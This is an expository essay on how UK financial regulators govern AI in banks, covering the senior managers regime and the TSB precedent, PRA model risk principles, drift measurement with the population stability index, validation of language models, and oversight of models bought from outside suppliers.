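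Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that 84% of firms in that year's survey said they had someone accountable for their approach to AI, but most named three or more accountable people or bodies. Sharing responsibility is reasonable if each has a distinct job, but it also makes it easier for each to assume that another has checked the model, which is the problem the senior managers regime was supposed to solve. Mondaq advises firms to be ready to say who oversees their models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them.

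One remedy would be a new senior management function for AI. Geale told the Treasury Committee that he was not sure one was needed, because the existing framework would cover it. With an AI manager, supervisors would know whom to contact, and at least one person would have a complete list of the firm's models. But that manager would have to answer for loans, insurance claims and fraud checks without running any of them, and the head of lending might start to treat the lending model as someone else's responsibility. A firm can get most of the benefit by asking an existing manager to keep the list.

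### The TSB precedent

The closest precedent is an IT project that did not involve AI. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform. The data moved successfully, but the platform immediately failed, and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. Service did not return to normal until December. In 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined the bank a total of £48.65 million. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time of the move, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled.

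TSB had outsourced much of the work to SABIS, a technology company in the same Spanish banking group, which itself depended on many other suppliers. The PRA found in its final notice that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed this outsourcing properly. TSB did not formally reassess during the project whether SABIS could do the job. Abarca also did not get enough assurance that SABIS was ready to run the platform. SABIS had confirmed that it was, but it relied partly on statements from its own suppliers, some of whom described what they expected to do rather than what they had finished.

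The PRA therefore penalised him for accepting an answer he should have questioned. It did not have to show that he had caused the technical fault or could have found it himself. The same reasoning would apply to a head of lending who buys a model after the supplier confirms it "has been tested". She should ask what it was tested on, whether that included people like the bank's customers, and what the results were.

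Other parts of the case apply less well to AI. A migration has a date, and everyone involved knows someone must decide whether to go ahead, whereas a lending model can get worse gradually, with no obvious moment for a decision. TSB's failure was also obvious, but borrowers with unaffordable loans may struggle for a year before anyone connects their cases. People in banking had a fair idea of what a platform ready for launch looks like, but there is no agreed standard for when a language model is ready for conversations with borrowers. A small lender may also get few answers from a large AI developer, while TSB could put detailed questions to a sister company.

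The Abarca case is also a limited legal precedent. The PRA relied on the conduct rule about complying with regulation, so the case did not test the duty of responsibility. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal examined the PRA's reasoning. His fine was small compared with TSB's, although the damage to an executive's reputation may deter others more than the fine.

### Control without explanation

Innovate Finance, the trade body for UK financial technology companies, objects that managers who use the most complex AI models cannot meet the regime's requirements, however careful they are. They must show that they understood and controlled the risks in their area, but nobody can fully explain why these models produce the outputs they do.

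Industry surveys support the factual part of this. Tom Mutton gave MPs two versions of one finding, and on the likelier version, only 34% of firms' managements said they fully understood their models. The 2026 survey suggests bought-in models are the main difficulty. Lewis Silkin reported that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did for systems from outside suppliers.

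Geale replied that "I did not understand it" is not a defence. The plea may even count against a manager, because one factor the FCA considers is whether the manager took steps to understand their area.

That doesn't fully answer Innovate Finance, which is worried about managers who try to understand a model and can't. A better answer is that a manager can control a system without being able to explain each output. The head of lending may never know why the model gave one applicant a 7% chance of default and another 9%, but she can still cap the size of loans, limit the data the model uses, and have staff compare its income estimates with payslips for 500 applicants every month. Staff can make that comparison without knowing how the model works, and it would probably have caught the savings transfers.

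Firms have made much the same argument. At the Bank of England's roundtables, several participants said the traditional emphasis on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs was no longer workable for the most complex AI. They wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the wider system can do. If the regulators agree, a manager can take reasonable steps to oversee a model even if nobody can explain how it produces its outputs.

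The objection is still serious for language models and agents. A lending model produces one number, and staff can check it against what borrowers later do. But a language model can go wrong in ways that nobody thought to test, and a rare failure may not appear in a sample of 500 conversations. Addleshaw Goddard notes that due diligence may also be unrealistic where a supplier keeps its model's workings secret. A manager in that position can refuse to use the tool for anything important, and the regime arguably should push managers to do so, in which case it would work partly by keeping some models out of use.

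Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Treasury Committee appears to have heard that fear of personal liability may be holding back AI in some areas. Geale described the same caution as a benefit and attributed it to managers knowing that "the buck stops with an individual". They may both be right, since caution can lead to better testing but can also keep out tools that would have led to better treatment of customers. Nobody seems to have measured how much of each occurs.

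Firms have become less comfortable with uncertainty about how the senior managers regime applies to AI, though they don't want a different regime. In the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), a summary of responses to a discussion paper, respondents considered the regime sufficient for the risks of AI. In *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, its submission to the later Mills Review, the industry body TheCityUK asked for "targeted clarity" on how the regime applies. Some of its members wanted non-binding examples, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a real problem.

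### Approvers, observers and the responsibility gap

Mills found that the regime works effectively while AI assists people, which covers the first three of his five human roles. When the human is an approver, accountability remains clear but oversight gets harder. He expects real strain when the human is an observer, because a firm would find it difficult to show that anyone had meaningful control. He writes that accountability in that role "remains clear but harder to exercise". The head of lending would still be named in the statement of responsibilities, but she could influence individual loans only through the limits she had set beforehand.

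This assessment rests on firms' submissions and on judgement, since no regulator has brought a case that would test it. It may also overstate how new the situation is. A head of lending with 200 human underwriters doesn't approve each loan either. She sets policy, reads reports and steps in when something looks wrong, so she is already an observer in Mills's terms, without any AI.

Overseeing a model differs from overseeing underwriters, though. A senior manager could ask an underwriter why he approved a loan and usually get a useful answer. Underwriters also tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas a single model can repeat the same mistake 3,000 times before the monthly report arrives. So she probably needs to check more often than she did before and have a way to stop the model quickly.

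For the strain in accountability, Mills cites a philosophical literature on "responsibility gaps". Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for harm done by machines that learn. If a machine's makers and users could not have predicted what it would do, it seems unfair to blame them, and there is nobody else to blame. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argued that this runs together several different problems:

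- A culpability gap arises when nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain, to themselves or to those affected, what they did and why.
- A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an account of decisions made by public bodies.
- An active responsibility gap arises when the people who build and use a system are not aware enough, able enough or motivated enough to prevent harm.

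Naming a senior manager helps most with the last of these. The head of lending has a personal reason to ask difficult questions about the model before it launches, and nobody can tell her that it is outside her responsibility. Naming her helps much less with explanation. A borrower who asks why the bank lent him more than he could repay may learn that the model overestimated his income, but having a named manager won't explain why it did. The public gap matters less here because banks are private companies, although a similar problem would arise if a supervisor could not get a clear account of the bank's decisions.

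Naming a senior manager does not close the culpability gap. If she took every reasonable step and the model still failed, she is not to blame, and perhaps nobody is. Parliament could have closed the gap on paper by making managers liable for every breach in their area, but this would punish people who had done nothing wrong, and sensible managers might avoid any job that involved AI. The present rule seems better to me, both because it is fairer and because it preserves the reward for being careful.

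Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is "meaningful human control", a phrase that Mills borrows, and it has two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, so a lending model should change its answer when an applicant's ability to repay changes, but not when she moves her savings. The system's actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both its capabilities and their own responsibility for it. A manager who has signed a statement of responsibilities but knows little about the model meets only half of the second condition.

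Mills thinks the strain could ease because future models may be less opaque and better tools for checking them may help managers take reasonable steps. He recommended that, in the meantime, the FCA clarify what those steps are.

### The October 2026 findings and reform of the regime

The FCA's examples of October 2026 provide some of that clarity. According to National Law Review, good practice includes senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas, and seeking information and expertise where they need it. This suggests a head of lending may rely on specialists if she asks them the right questions. The examples do not settle how much assurance she needs before she can approve a model, which the Treasury Committee had asked about.

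Some firms started using AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate them or to challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, so their records were incomplete. This is dangerous for the managers concerned because the regulator, which has to prove its case, can do so more easily when a manager has no record of having asked any questions.

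The Paypers reported that the FCA thinks many firms still invest too little in governance, and that some had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed. The 2026 survey also found that controls were weaker after deployment than before it. Since the duty of responsibility also covers continuing breaches, a manager who tested a model thoroughly but then stopped monitoring it could still be held responsible. The FCA also said that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, so managers will have more to disclose.

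The regime is under review for reasons largely unrelated to AI. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed to let the regulators approve fewer senior roles in advance. It also proposed to remove from legislation the certification rules, which cover less senior staff whose work could cause significant harm. The FCA and the PRA consulted on smaller changes, including less frequent updates to statements of responsibilities. Akin's *September 2026* (2026), a law firm's round-up, still listed the review among that autumn's regulatory developments.

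The 2025 proposals would keep the duty of responsibility, so the head of lending would answer for her model much as she does now. But less frequent updates to statements of responsibilities could cause a problem, because firms move AI projects between departments quickly. A statement several months old may name a manager who no longer runs the model. The certification rules cover people who approve or monitor trading algorithms, but have no matching category for people who do the same for lending models.

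## Testing a model before use and watching it afterwards

When a senior manager has to show that she took reasonable steps over a lending model, her best evidence is likely to be the bank's record of how it tested the model and what it did when the results changed. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23, describes what large banks should do and write down. It defines model risk as the potential for harm from errors in a model or from inappropriate use of its outputs. A model with no mistakes in its code can therefore still create model risk, for example if a bank builds it on loans of up to £5,000 and then uses it for loans of £15,000.

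### Which firms SS1/23 covers

SS1/23 took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to UK banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, but only if they have permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, which they must hold to absorb losses. At those firms it covers every model that informs a business decision, including models unrelated to capital. It does not apply to insurers, credit unions or UK branches of foreign banks.

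This boundary depends on how a bank calculates its capital and has little to do with AI. An online bank could decide every loan with machine learning and still fall outside SS1/23 if it calculates its capital with the regulators' standard formulas. Deloitte's *From Principle to Practice* called this limit the one significant change from the PRA's original proposal. The PRA was to explain later how the policy would apply to other banks.

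For now, the PRA invites smaller banks to consider the principles but doesn't expect them to comply. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), a set of minor amendments, confirmed that these banks use an older statement, SS3/18, for their stress-test models. A smaller bank's lending model or chatbot is still covered by the general rules on systems and controls and the Consumer Duty, but neither gives a comparable list of steps.

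SS1/23 sets expectations, not rules, even for large banks. The PRA would probably not penalise a bank just for departing from it, but could use the departure as evidence that the bank had broken the underlying rules on risk control. Addleshaw Goddard says SS1/23 has "enforcement bite". Banks must assess themselves against it at least once a year and show the results to their boards. They don't routinely send these assessments to the PRA, but must provide them on request.

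### From the inventory to approval

All five principles in SS1/23 would apply at some point to the personal loan model that estimates applicants' income from their current accounts.

Principle 1 covers identification and classification. The bank enters the model in an inventory, which records what it is for, who is responsible for it, what its known limitations are and when someone last checked it. The entry should also give the model's "operating boundaries", the range of data the developers used to build it. The loan model's data might cover only salaried customers who borrowed up to £5,000 while unemployment was between 4% and 5%. If unemployment reaches 8%, the bank should assume the model has become riskier, even if its results still look normal.

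The bank then puts the model in a tier, based on how much depends on it and how complex it is. It checks models in higher tiers more thoroughly and more often. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides that supervisors presented to banks, described firms whose policy rated every AI model as at least medium complexity but whose inventories listed some as low. The PRA also warned that a technique can look minor in one portfolio but matter a great deal if the bank uses it in many.

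Under Principle 2, which covers governance, the board decides how much model risk it will accept, including how large an error it will tolerate. For example, it might require actual defaults to stay within 20% of the number the model predicted. The PRA suggests setting these limits before launch, which is sensible because a bank that has already seen the results can choose a limit the model meets. One senior manager, perhaps the chief risk officer, is responsible for model risk management as a whole, but the head of lending is still responsible for her own model.

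Development and use come under Principle 3. The developers must show that their data represent the people who will apply. They test the model on past loans and on plausible future conditions, and where practicable compare it with a "challenger", a different model that does the same job. A common test is to train the model without a fifth of the past loans, then see how well it predicts which of those defaulted. The PRA pointed out that this can miss unrepresentative data, because the training and test loans come from the same sample. If the bank has only lent to salaried employees, the test cannot show how the model will perform for self-employed applicants.

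Firms tend to test models on tidy data and then use them on messy data, which makes the test results too optimistic. Where AI performs only slightly better than a traditional technique, the PRA suggests that the simpler model may be the better choice.

Principle 4 requires independent validation by people who did not help build the model and have no stake in whether the bank approves it. They examine the data and theory behind the model, run their own tests, and check that the software in use calculates what the developers intended. They might find that the loan model predicts poorly for people with irregular incomes, and recommend approval on condition that an underwriter decides those cases. A committee then approves the model on those terms.

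Validators of machine-learning models often rely on tools, such as SHAP and LIME, that estimate how much each input contributed to a result. In its slides, the PRA concluded that such tools are "likely to mislead" about how a model behaves. Their estimates depend on the assumption that inputs are unrelated to one another, but in bank data they usually are related. For example, people with higher incomes tend to have higher balances. Ivona Cickovic and Andrea Serafino, two researchers at the Bank of England, compared the tools' rankings of inputs with the true order of importance. In one case, the 35th most important input was ranked second.

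This finding is a problem for a bank that has shown its board SHAP charts as proof that it understands its model. It also makes it harder to insist that firms explain complex models before using them, since some of the usual explanations may be wrong.

### Measuring drift

Validation shows how the model performed on the data available at the time. After launch, the applicants, the economy or the incoming data may change. This change is called drift, and it makes the earlier tests less reliable. Defaults can reveal drift, but a borrower may take a year to default, so the bank also watches for changes in the scores.

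The population stability index is a common measure in credit scoring. The bank sorts applicants into bands by score and compares the share in each band now with the share it expected. If *e* is the expected share in a band and *a* is the actual share, the index is the sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a/e), where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the bank expected 20% of applicants to be low risk, 50% medium and 30% high. Six months after launch the shares are 30%, 50% and 20%:

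| Band | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Medium risk | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.041 |
| Index | | | | | about 0.08 |

A band's product is never negative, because the two numbers multiplied always have the same sign. Changes in different bands therefore can't cancel out.

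By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little has changed, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher suggests a major shift that may require a new model. The loan model's index is 0.08, so it passes. But if the bank refuses everyone in the high-risk band, it now accepts 80% of applicants instead of 70%, which is 1,000 more loans for every 10,000 applications. The bank may have attracted safer customers, or the model may have started to count transfers from applicants' own savings as earnings, making them look safer than they are.

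The index doesn't show which of these explanations is right, or even the direction of the change, since a move from 30/50/20 to 20/50/30 would also give 0.08. Someone has to look at the bands to see what changed and then find out why.

The thresholds also ignore the number of applicants. With three bands and 1,000 applicants in each period, chance alone would push the index above about 0.012 only one time in twenty, so 0.08 would be strong evidence of a real change. With 50 applicants in each period, that figure rises to about 0.24, and 0.08 could easily be due to chance. A large bank that waits for 0.1 may therefore miss a real change, while a small lender may react to random variation.

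The choice of baseline also affects whether a bank detects a shift. Suppose the same shift happens over five months, with two percentage points moving from the high-risk band to the low-risk band each month. A bank that compares each month with the one before gets an index of about 0.003 every time and misses the shift. The PRA raised a similar concern about models that recalibrate themselves, and suggested that firms track the cumulative effect of changes that are each too small to count as material.

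The index's most serious limitation is that it doesn't measure whether scores still predict defaults. If the shares stay at 20/50/30 but a recession makes medium-risk borrowers default twice as often as predicted, the index is still zero. To detect this, the bank must compare its predictions with borrowers' actual repayments. Missed first payments give an early warning, and monthly checks of estimated incomes against payslips can reveal some faults before any payment is due. Even then, the bank won't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

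SS1/23 lets banks decide how often to check a model, depending on its tier. The PRA found that firms' policies generally set no numerical limits. It thought checks every six months might be too infrequent for AI models that recalibrate themselves. At 10,000 applications a month, the shift in the table would produce 6,000 extra loans in six months.

### Correcting and withdrawing a model

Principle 5 covers what a bank does when a model performs badly. Suppose the payslip checks show that the loan model overestimates income by 15% for customers with savings accounts. The bank could reduce its estimates for those customers, which is called a "post-model adjustment". The PRA expects an independent review of any such adjustment, and results shown with and without it. If a bank keeps making the same adjustment, it should consider whether the model's design is wrong.

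The bank could also restrict the model, perhaps by sending applicants with savings accounts to an underwriter. Because AI models can deteriorate abruptly, the PRA suggested that firms approve a fallback model in advance and, in extreme cases, have a kill switch. But a fallback has to be able to handle the work. A bank that has cut its underwriting team from 200 people to 20 can't switch off the model and immediately have people decide every application.

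If the developers can't fix the fault, the bank withdraws the model but keeps its inventory entry. The reasons for the withdrawal may help whoever builds the next model, and the old one may be useful as a challenger.

### Why language models don't fit the process

SS1/23 was clearly written with numerical models in mind, but its definition of a model includes those with "qualitative" outputs, which is broad enough to cover a chatbot. The PRA also treats models as riskier when their outputs are hard to predict or reproduce, and a language model's outputs are both.

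A language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a bank's chatbot answers one question about arrears falsely 1% of the time. A validator who asks it once has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Asking 100 times gives a 63% chance of seeing at least one false answer, and reaching 95% takes about 300 attempts. Someone has to read all those answers, and customers will phrase the question in ways the validator never tried. If 50,000 borrowers a year ask it, about 500 will get a false answer. A bank can reduce the randomness, but a small change in the customer's wording may still change the answer.

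The model may also change after the bank has tested it. Many banks use a supplier's language model, which the supplier may update between validations. The PRA expects new tests after a material change, but the bank may not know that the model has changed. As a precaution, the bank can ask the chatbot the same few hundred questions every night and investigate if the answers change. This can detect only updates that affect the answers to those questions.

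Language models are also harder to inventory. A credit model may have a clear purpose, such as "estimates the probability of default on personal loans", and its developers can describe the data behind it. A language model has no such single purpose, and people will keep finding new uses for it, so a bank cannot compile a complete list of uses to test. The bank can list each approved use separately and block the rest, which makes the inventory manageable but gives up some of the flexibility that made the model attractive. It also has to check that staff keep to the list.

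Monitoring is also harder. The stability index could show that the chatbot now passes fewer borrowers to staff, but not whether its answers to the other borrowers were true.

### What firms told the Bank and the PRA

The Bank of England held three roundtables in late 2025, one each for large international banks, other UK banks and insurers, and published a summary in February 2026. Several participants praised SS1/23 as pragmatic. Several also said their traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable in its current form as generative AI and agents spread, so they called for more testing and monitoring.

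Firms' risk departments were cautious about AI, which could delay its introduction. Participants disagreed about whether they were cautious to the right degree. They attributed the caution partly to a shortage of people with AI skills, and partly to a wish to prove beyond doubt that the firm was meeting supervisors' expectations. Some wanted the regulators to share examples of good and bad practice, or to bring experts together to agree on what counts as each.

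The PRA had separately met chief risk officers from 21 firms on 20 and 22 October and presented the slides on tiers, explanation tools and monitoring (PRA, 2025). Earlier that month, the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) had gathered heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies and found gaps in how the firms classified, listed, monitored and validated AI models. Oliver Wyman has a commercial interest in finding such gaps, but the PRA was reporting similar ones.

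The PRA's own warning about explanation tools supports the firms' view, though that view needs some scepticism because firms would prefer less demanding validation. Testing outcomes may not be enough, however. It works well for common errors in a narrow task, such as a chatbot giving the wrong telephone number, but much less well for rare and serious errors, as the 300 attempts at a single question suggest, or for conditions that haven't occurred yet.

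The debate continued in the AI Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA set up with industry. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record that firms often classify generative AI as high risk under frameworks such as SS1/23, which makes it hard to keep controls in proportion. A tool that tidies meeting notes might get much the same scrutiny as one that deals with borrowers. Firms may be partly causing this themselves, because under SS1/23 they should consider a model's importance as well as its complexity, and a tool for meeting notes is rarely important.

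Members working on explainability suggested taking "mitigating factors" into account, such as strict limits on what a system can do. That seems reasonable for minor tools, but SS1/23 bases its complexity rating on the risk before any mitigation. If a bank's controls can lower a model's rating, the model may get fewer checks because of controls that nobody has properly tested. The members also proposed validating the whole system as well as each component, since suppliers can update components independently. This seems easier to defend, because a customer deals with the whole system.

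The regulators have agreed with the general point but have not yet changed the principles to reflect it. In April 2026, Sarah Breeden wrote that the roundtables had given the Bank of England important insights into the need for risk management to evolve as firms adopt more complex AI. She said the Bank intended to build on SS1/23 during 2026, drawing on good practice it had seen at firms, and to hold more roundtables. The PRA did amend SS1/23 that month, but only to clarify that firms don't have to meet its expectations to have capital models approved. Validators therefore still have to assess the "conceptual soundness" of a language model's underlying theory, which even its developers may be unable to do.

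### AI Live Testing

The FCA lets some firms test AI systems under supervision. In AI Live Testing, which it confirmed in September 2025, a firm tries out a system in real conditions with the FCA's support. A related scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, is for earlier-stage experiments.

Live Testing is small. The FCA selected eight firms for the second group in April 2026, according to *UK financial services AI*, a software vendor's guide (Braidwood, 2026). But interest in the FCA's wider programme is growing. In October, Jessica Rusu of the FCA told MPs that applications to its AI Lab and sandbox had risen by roughly 50% in a year and included several trials of payments by AI agents. Most participants in the Bank's roundtables thought these schemes were enough and saw no case for another sandbox at the Bank or the PRA.

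The FCA drew partly on Live Testing for its October 2026 examples of good and poor practice. Good practice included testing before launch and monitoring outcomes afterwards. The Paypers described one firm where an independent ethics panel reviewed proposed uses of AI before deployment. It also reported that the FCA expects firms to stress-test their systems and keep fallbacks, and that the FCA thinks AI agents need "continuous, conditional assurance". This presumably means an agent may keep running only while it keeps passing its checks.

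Lewis Silkin noted a criticism of firms that concentrated on explaining how a model works instead of showing that customers got good outcomes. This puts the FCA's position fairly close to what firms said at the Bank's roundtables. Good customer outcomes may not be enough for the PRA, though, because a model can produce good outcomes for this year's customers and still lose the bank a great deal of money in the next recession.

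The examples give firms useful ideas but are weak evidence that Live Testing makes AI safer. The participants volunteered and the FCA selected them, so they may well be more careful than most firms. To show that the scheme works, the FCA would have to compare outcomes for their customers with outcomes for customers of similar firms that launched AI without it.

### More checks before launch than after

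The Bank and FCA's 2026 survey suggests that most firms have the formal parts of this process. Lewis Silkin reported that 94% of respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% had central forums for governance or model risk. These percentages may refer to the 105 firms that completed the full survey. The firms were describing themselves, and a firm can have a policy without following it.

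Lewis Silkin said that, to manage data risks, firms widely reported human approval and reviews before launch, but that ongoing monitoring, periodic review and tests for data leaks were "significantly less common". It gave no percentages, so the size of the gap is unclear. A gap is plausible, because the PRA had found weaknesses in banks' monitoring a year earlier.

This is the wrong way round for language models, which are hard to test thoroughly in advance and may change after launch. One likely reason for the imbalance is that a launch, like TSB's migration, forces someone to decide, and nothing comparable happens afterwards. Banks could partly correct this by giving each approval an expiry date. The loan model would then stop after, say, six months unless the head of lending had seen recent results and signed off another six.

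## AI models bought from outside suppliers

An expiry date on a model's approval is less useful if the model can change before then, and a bank that buys its model may not control when it changes. The bank is still responsible for the results. Under the FCA's outsourcing rules, a firm that outsources an important function remains fully responsible for meeting its regulatory obligations, and its senior managers can't delegate their responsibility to the supplier. Otherwise a bank could avoid the Consumer Duty by buying its chatbot instead of building it, and the FCA would have to pursue a software company that it doesn't authorise. Consumer law is similar. Legal 500 noted that, under the Competition and Markets Authority's October 2026 guidance on AI agents, a business is responsible for an agent it uses even if a supplier provides it.

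### What the rules require of the buyer

Suppose a bank wants to buy a tool that reads customers' complaints and recommends whether to uphold or reject each one. The vendor built the tool around a language model that it rents from a large AI developer, and the developer runs the model on a cloud company's computers. The bank would sign a contract only with the vendor, but it would depend on all three companies.

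The main requirements are in SYSC 8, a chapter of the FCA's Handbook, and, for banks and insurers, in SS2/21, the PRA's supervisory statement on outsourcing. Before signing a contract, a bank must carry out due diligence, checking that the vendor has the skill, staff and money to provide the service and finding out which other companies the vendor relies on. If the arrangement is material, the bank should tell the PRA in advance.

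The written contract should cover data security, service levels, incidents, termination and how much notice the supplier must give before changing the tool. It should also give the bank, its auditors and the regulators the right to obtain information and carry out inspections. The bank needs exit plans for both an orderly move to another supplier and a sudden end to the arrangement, for example if the supplier becomes insolvent.

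Audit rights give a bank only limited oversight of a supplier's AI model. The bank's right to inspect the vendor may not extend to the model's developer, and an auditor who visits a data centre can learn whether the servers are secure but not why the model rejected a complaint. SS2/21 allows banks to use certificates and audits that they share with a supplier's other customers, but the PRA expects them to judge whether their contents are adequate rather than treat a certificate as proof by itself.

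Buying software rather than outsourcing a service doesn't exempt a bank from these expectations. SS2/21 gives off-the-shelf machine-learning models as an example of a purchase that may not count as outsourcing, but says firms should still have suitable controls where the purchase is material.

Lewis Silkin reported that firms in the 2026 survey were negotiating over audit rights, model updates, liability, and information about models' training data and limitations. A large bank may get much of what it asks for, but a small lender that accepts a developer's standard terms probably won't, even though it has the same duties to customers.

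### What a firm can learn through an interface

Most buyers of a large language model never receive a copy of it. Their software sends text to the developer through an interface, usually called an API, and gets text back. Buyers can learn a good deal from these exchanges about how the model behaves, but very little about how it works.

| What the bank wants to know | What it can find out through the interface |
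|---|---|
| Does the tool judge complaints correctly? | It can run past complaints with known outcomes and count the errors |
| Does it treat similar customers alike? | It can change only the name or the spelling in a complaint and compare the answers |
| What did the model learn from? | Almost nothing, so it depends on what the developer discloses |
| Had the model already seen the test cases? | It can't be sure, so its own unpublished complaints make a better test than public ones |
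| Has the model changed since last week? | It can see that answers differ, but not what the developer altered |

At the AI Consortium's February 2026 meeting, members discussed firms' limited visibility of model design, performance changes and update schedules, and how vendors often change their models at short notice. Many developers let customers stay on a version of a model fixed at a particular date, which protects them from such changes until the developer retires that version.

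A model's behaviour can change sharply between versions. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released three months apart, whether certain numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The older version had tended to answer "prime" whatever the number, and the newer one "not prime", so the model had not become worse at mathematics. A similar change would still matter to a bank if its complaints tool switched from usually answering "uphold" to usually answering "reject".

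### Whether vendor assurance is enough

Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in the 2026 survey, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that they made up 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Only about 7% of all systems had that rating. These figures imply that roughly one in ten bought systems was highly material, compared with one in twenty of those that firms built themselves. So firms rely more heavily on suppliers for the systems where mistakes matter most. But since ten respondents held most of the highly material systems, the 53% may largely reflect the choices of a few big firms.

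For highly material third-party systems, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements, and 24% reported deep knowledge of the systems. Wraight described respondents as relying on assurance and contracts "instead" of deep knowledge. If both percentages refer to the same respondents, at least a few firms had both, because the figures add up to 105%. The 81% figure also does not measure how many firms ran their own tests.

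Vendor assurance alone would almost certainly be inadequate oversight of a highly material system, as the TSB case suggests. A contract that sets out who bears a loss doesn't help anyone notice it. Under SS1/23, large banks should validate their own use of a vendor's model and monitor it against their own results.

Some reliance on the developer is unavoidable because only the developer knows what data it used or how it secured the model. A bank can reasonably accept the developer's evidence on these points if somebody competent reads it and the bank limits its use of the tool where the evidence is thin. But the bank should check whether the tool decides its own customers' complaints correctly, because it can do that without the supplier's help.

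Wraight reported that 54% of respondents named applying model risk principles to vendors' models as a governance difficulty, and 34% cited limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI. After engaging with around 140 firms during 2025, the FCA called it a "challenge" for firms to assess whether suppliers' AI activities fit their own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). The standard under the Consumer Duty is what a prudent firm would do, and common practice can fall short of that, so it may not be enough for a firm to show that it did what four-fifths of the industry does.

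### An overnight update to the complaints tool

Suppose the bank bought the complaints tool from a vendor that built it on another developer's language model. The bank receives 400 complaints a day, and the tool normally rejects 160 of them. On Tuesday night the developer updates the model without telling the vendor. The new version follows instructions more literally and treats any complaint without an exact date as unproven. The tool now rejects 240 complaints a day, and the extra 80 are all valid.

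If an updated model leads a bank to reject complaints it would previously have upheld, the developer is unlikely to notice, since the new version may do better on the developer's own tests. Customers know that the bank rejected their complaints, but not that the update changed the outcome. They have six months to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but many won't, and its first decisions may take months. Bank staff who see one letter at a time may also miss the change, because each refusal may seem plausible on its own.

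The bank could spot the change on Wednesday by counting rejections. If the true rejection rate were still 40%, the daily number would fall between about 140 and 180 on 19 days out of 20, so 240 is clearly too many to be chance. A bank that checks this figure once a month could miss the change for 20 working days and turn away 1,600 people with valid complaints. The bank would not find a subtler fault this way, such as 8 extra rejections a day, or an update that rejected more valid complaints and upheld more invalid ones. To find these faults, it would have to rerun old complaints with known outcomes or have experienced staff decide a sample themselves.

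Once somebody notices the problem, the bank must act, because FCA rules require it to investigate complaints competently, diligently and impartially, whoever made its software. It should stop using the tool or return to the earlier version, if that is still available, and have staff take over. It should then find every complaint the tool rejected since Tuesday night and reopen the doubtful ones without waiting for customers to write again. It would probably also have to tell the FCA. The vendor and the developer need only do what their contracts and the general law require.

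The bank also has to pay customers before it recovers anything from the vendor. If it owes each of the 1,600 customers £150, it must pay £240,000, plus staff time and the Ombudsman's case fees. It can claim against the vendor for breach of contract, but software contracts often cap liability, commonly at about a year's fees. With a cap of £100,000, the bank would bear at least £140,000 of the redress. If the contract allowed updates without notice and promised no particular accuracy, the bank might recover nothing. If a daily count had led the bank to stop the tool at the end of Wednesday, it would have owed customers only £12,000, saving more than it could recover from the vendor under a £100,000 cap.

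### When a supplier's service stops

The operational resilience rules, which have applied in full to banks, insurers and some other firms since March 2025, are mainly about services that stop, but the complaints tool kept running the whole time. Under the rules, a firm identifies its "important business services", whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten markets or the firm's own soundness. For each one it sets an "impact tolerance", the most disruption it could accept, usually including a length of time. It then maps the people, systems and suppliers behind the service and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible conditions.

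Suppose a bank sets a tolerance of 24 hours for disruption to customer payments, and a bought AI model screens each payment for fraud. If the model's supplier goes offline at 9 a.m., the bank needs another safe way to process payments by 9 a.m. the next day. It can't extend the deadline, even if the supplier was at fault. City AM's *UK financial system exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks* reported that a failure at another supplier, Amazon Web Services, had caused an outage at Lloyds and Halifax.

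A second model from another developer is the obvious fallback, but it may run on the same cloud as the first. Lewis Silkin reported that the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the provider relationships in the 2026 survey, and the three largest suppliers of models through APIs for 54%. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested their exit plans. The bank also needs to test the second model in advance, because instructions refined for one model may work badly on another. For fraud screening, an older set of fixed rules might be a safer fallback, even if it blocks more genuine payments.

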